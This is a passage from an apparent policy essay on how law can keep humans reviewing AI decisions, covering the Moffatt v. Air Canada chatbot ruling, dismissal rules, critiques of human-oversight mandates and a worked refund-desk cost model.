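A government can also let companies choose their own checks and make them pay when a machine gets something wrong. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care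 to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't require a person to check anything. An airline could meet the standard of reasonable care with better software. In this case, speaking to an employee had made no difference. Moffatt had phoned Air Canada on the day of the death to ask about the discount, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claiming it later.

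Liability makes a check worth paying for when:

**p × r × D > k**

Here p is the share of answers that are wrong, r is the share of wronged customers who recover money, D is what each customer who recovers money costs the company, and k is the cost of checking one answer. This assumes the check catches every mistake. Suppose a check costs $1 and each customer who recovers money costs the company $812, as in Moffatt's case, ignoring the exchange rate. If the AI is wrong once in 100 answers, checking pays only if at least one in eight wronged customers recovers money. Few people would spend 15 months on a claim of this size, as Moffatt did. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, checking wouldn't pay even if every wronged customer recovered money.

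That last result isn't necessarily a failure of the law. If $812 covers all the harm, it makes little sense to spend $1,000 on checks to prevent it. The problem is that the company's calculation leaves out the losses of customers who never claim.

Moffatt also had a screenshot, but many customers couldn't prove what a chatbot told them. Bauer studies a similar difficulty in professional services, where a firm might promise compensation to show that its staff can still catch the AI's mistakes. If a client can prove only half of the mistakes, the firm has to promise twice the loss to cover the client's risk. But British and American courts can strike down agreed damages that are out of proportion to the loss. In Bauer's calculations for five occupations in each country, the promise could cover the client's risk only in British software development and British auditing. These modelled results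 suggest that a law requiring firms to keep records of what their AI did might help customers as much as higher damages would.

### Rules on dismissal

TechTarget reports that courts in China have limited companies' ability to cut staff because of AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had switched to AI and dismissed a man who collected map data. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when circumstances change in a major, unforeseeable way. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI didn't qualify because it was the company's own business decision.

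American rules mostly concern notice. New York asks companies to disclose when AI leads to layoffs, but TechTarget found in mid-2026 that no company had done so, although several chief executives have credited AI with letting them employ fewer people. Companies report their own reasons for layoffs, and most layoffs have more than one. In California, a state senate bill would require 60 days' notice of "technological displacement", and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in May 2026 to explore severance standards and support for displaced workers.

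These rules are worth having because they protect workers' income and give them time, but they do little to keep a human checkpoint. A company can move a reviewer to another job and leave the refusals unread. It can also stop hiring reviewers and let their number fall as people leave. If dismissal becomes expensive, firms may also hire fewer people or hire them through contractors.

Other laws concern software that dismisses workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) points out that weakening the GDPR could make these rights harder to use, because workers rely on the GDPR to obtain evidence of how the software treated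 them. California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

### Does a required reviewer do any good?

A company can comply with any law that requires a person in the process just by employing someone who approves everything. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. Worse, in Green's view, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility by pointing to the human.

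Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Maryland and Texas are among the American states whose new rules for government AI include human review. Spatola suggests that such states test whether officials can still detect a system's failures after using it for a long time.

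Green's remedy suits public agencies better than shops, since a shop's refund software wouldn't normally get a public hearing. But a regulator could still ask a large company for evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes, for instance by having it plant some. His criticism is strongest against laws that require only that a person be present. The Amsterdam court asked what Uber's staff had actually contributed, and a law could require inspectors to ask the same. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't reliably prevent the bias.

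Another objection comes from the law professor Orly Lobel, who argues in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) that lawmakers hold AI to a standard of perfection when they should compare it with the people who now make the decisions. In a later essay, *Automation Rights*, she argues that the law should also work out when to take humans out of the loop. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, a duty to let the person overrule it can hurt the people the duty is meant to protect. The experiments in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone partly support her.

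One reply is that those experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, while a person may also refuse a dishonest order or notice a fault that affects a whole batch. Another is that someone has to establish that the machine is better, and the company that wants to save the wages is the wrong party to judge. Lobel's argument seems right for decisions with clear outcomes that an outsider can verify, such as whether a refund matches the order price. It is weaker for disputed refunds, where the courier's record may be wrong. As a compromise between her view and a general duty of review, the machine could decide by default, with a person available to hear a customer who disputes the result.

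### Can companies move away from the rules?

Whether law can keep people in the process depends on whether it applies based on where the customer is or where the worker is. The Spanish law published in the BOE covers any company that sells to consumers in Spain and meets the size limits, wherever the company or its call centre is located. The GDPR and the AI Act also cover many foreign companies that serve people in the EU. A company can't escape such laws by moving its refund desk abroad, but it could stop selling in a small country, and regulators may struggle to collect a fine from a seller with no local office.

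Dismissal laws are easier to avoid because they protect workers in only one place. When Commonwealth Bank needed fewer people to answer chats, many who lost work were contractors in South Africa, so stricter Australian rules on dismissing employees might not have helped them. Such rules could even speed up replacement overseas, since foreign contracts would be the cheapest to cut.

### One refund desk under four rules

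Suppose the shop's AI decides 400 refund requests a week and refuses 40, four of them wrongly. Each wrong refusal costs a customer $400. A careful reviewer, paid $30 an hour, takes two minutes per case and corrects 80% of the wrong refusals. A reviewer who just clicks "approve" takes ten seconds and corrects 10%.

| Rule | Likely response | Wrong refusals left per week | Weekly cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
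| None | Nobody reads the decisions | 4 | $0 |
| A person must approve every decision | Careful review | 0.8 | $400 |
| A person must approve every decision | Clicking "approve" | 3.6 | $33 |
| A person must review every refusal | Careful review | 0.8 | $40 |
| The shop repays $400 to customers who prove their claim | Nobody reads the decisions | 4 | $0 |
| A tax of $9.45 on each decision that no person approves | Clicking "approve" | 3.6 | $33 |

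Compensation fails here because the shop keeps most of the money it wrongly withholds. If one wronged customer in 20 recovers a $400 refund, the shop pays back an average of $20 per wrong refusal and keeps $380. Careful review of refusals would save the shop money only if each wrong refusal cost it more than $412.50 on average, which covers the $400 refund and $12.50 of a reviewer's time for each mistake corrected. If one wronged customer in 20 wins, the award would have to exceed $8,250. A small-claims tribunal is unlikely to award that much over a coffee machine, though a regulator's fine for many such refusals could have the same effect. A company facing such a fine might improve its AI instead of hiring a reviewer, which would protect customers without keeping a person in the process.

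The tax on automated tasks was meant to correct for lost spending, not for mistakes. If one click is enough to avoid the tax, the shop saves $9.45 by paying about eight cents for the click.

Reviewing only the refusals costs a tenth as much as reviewing every decision and corrects as many wrong refusals. One refusal in ten is wrong, compared with one decision in 100, so a reviewer also has more reason to stay alert. The shop has its own reasons to catch refunds that it shouldn't have paid. But it could still appoint someone who confirms all 40 refusals without checking them. An inspector could test for this by submitting valid claims and counting how many are refused. If the shop wrongly refuses one claim in 100, the inspector would need about 300 test claims for a 95% chance of catching at least one.
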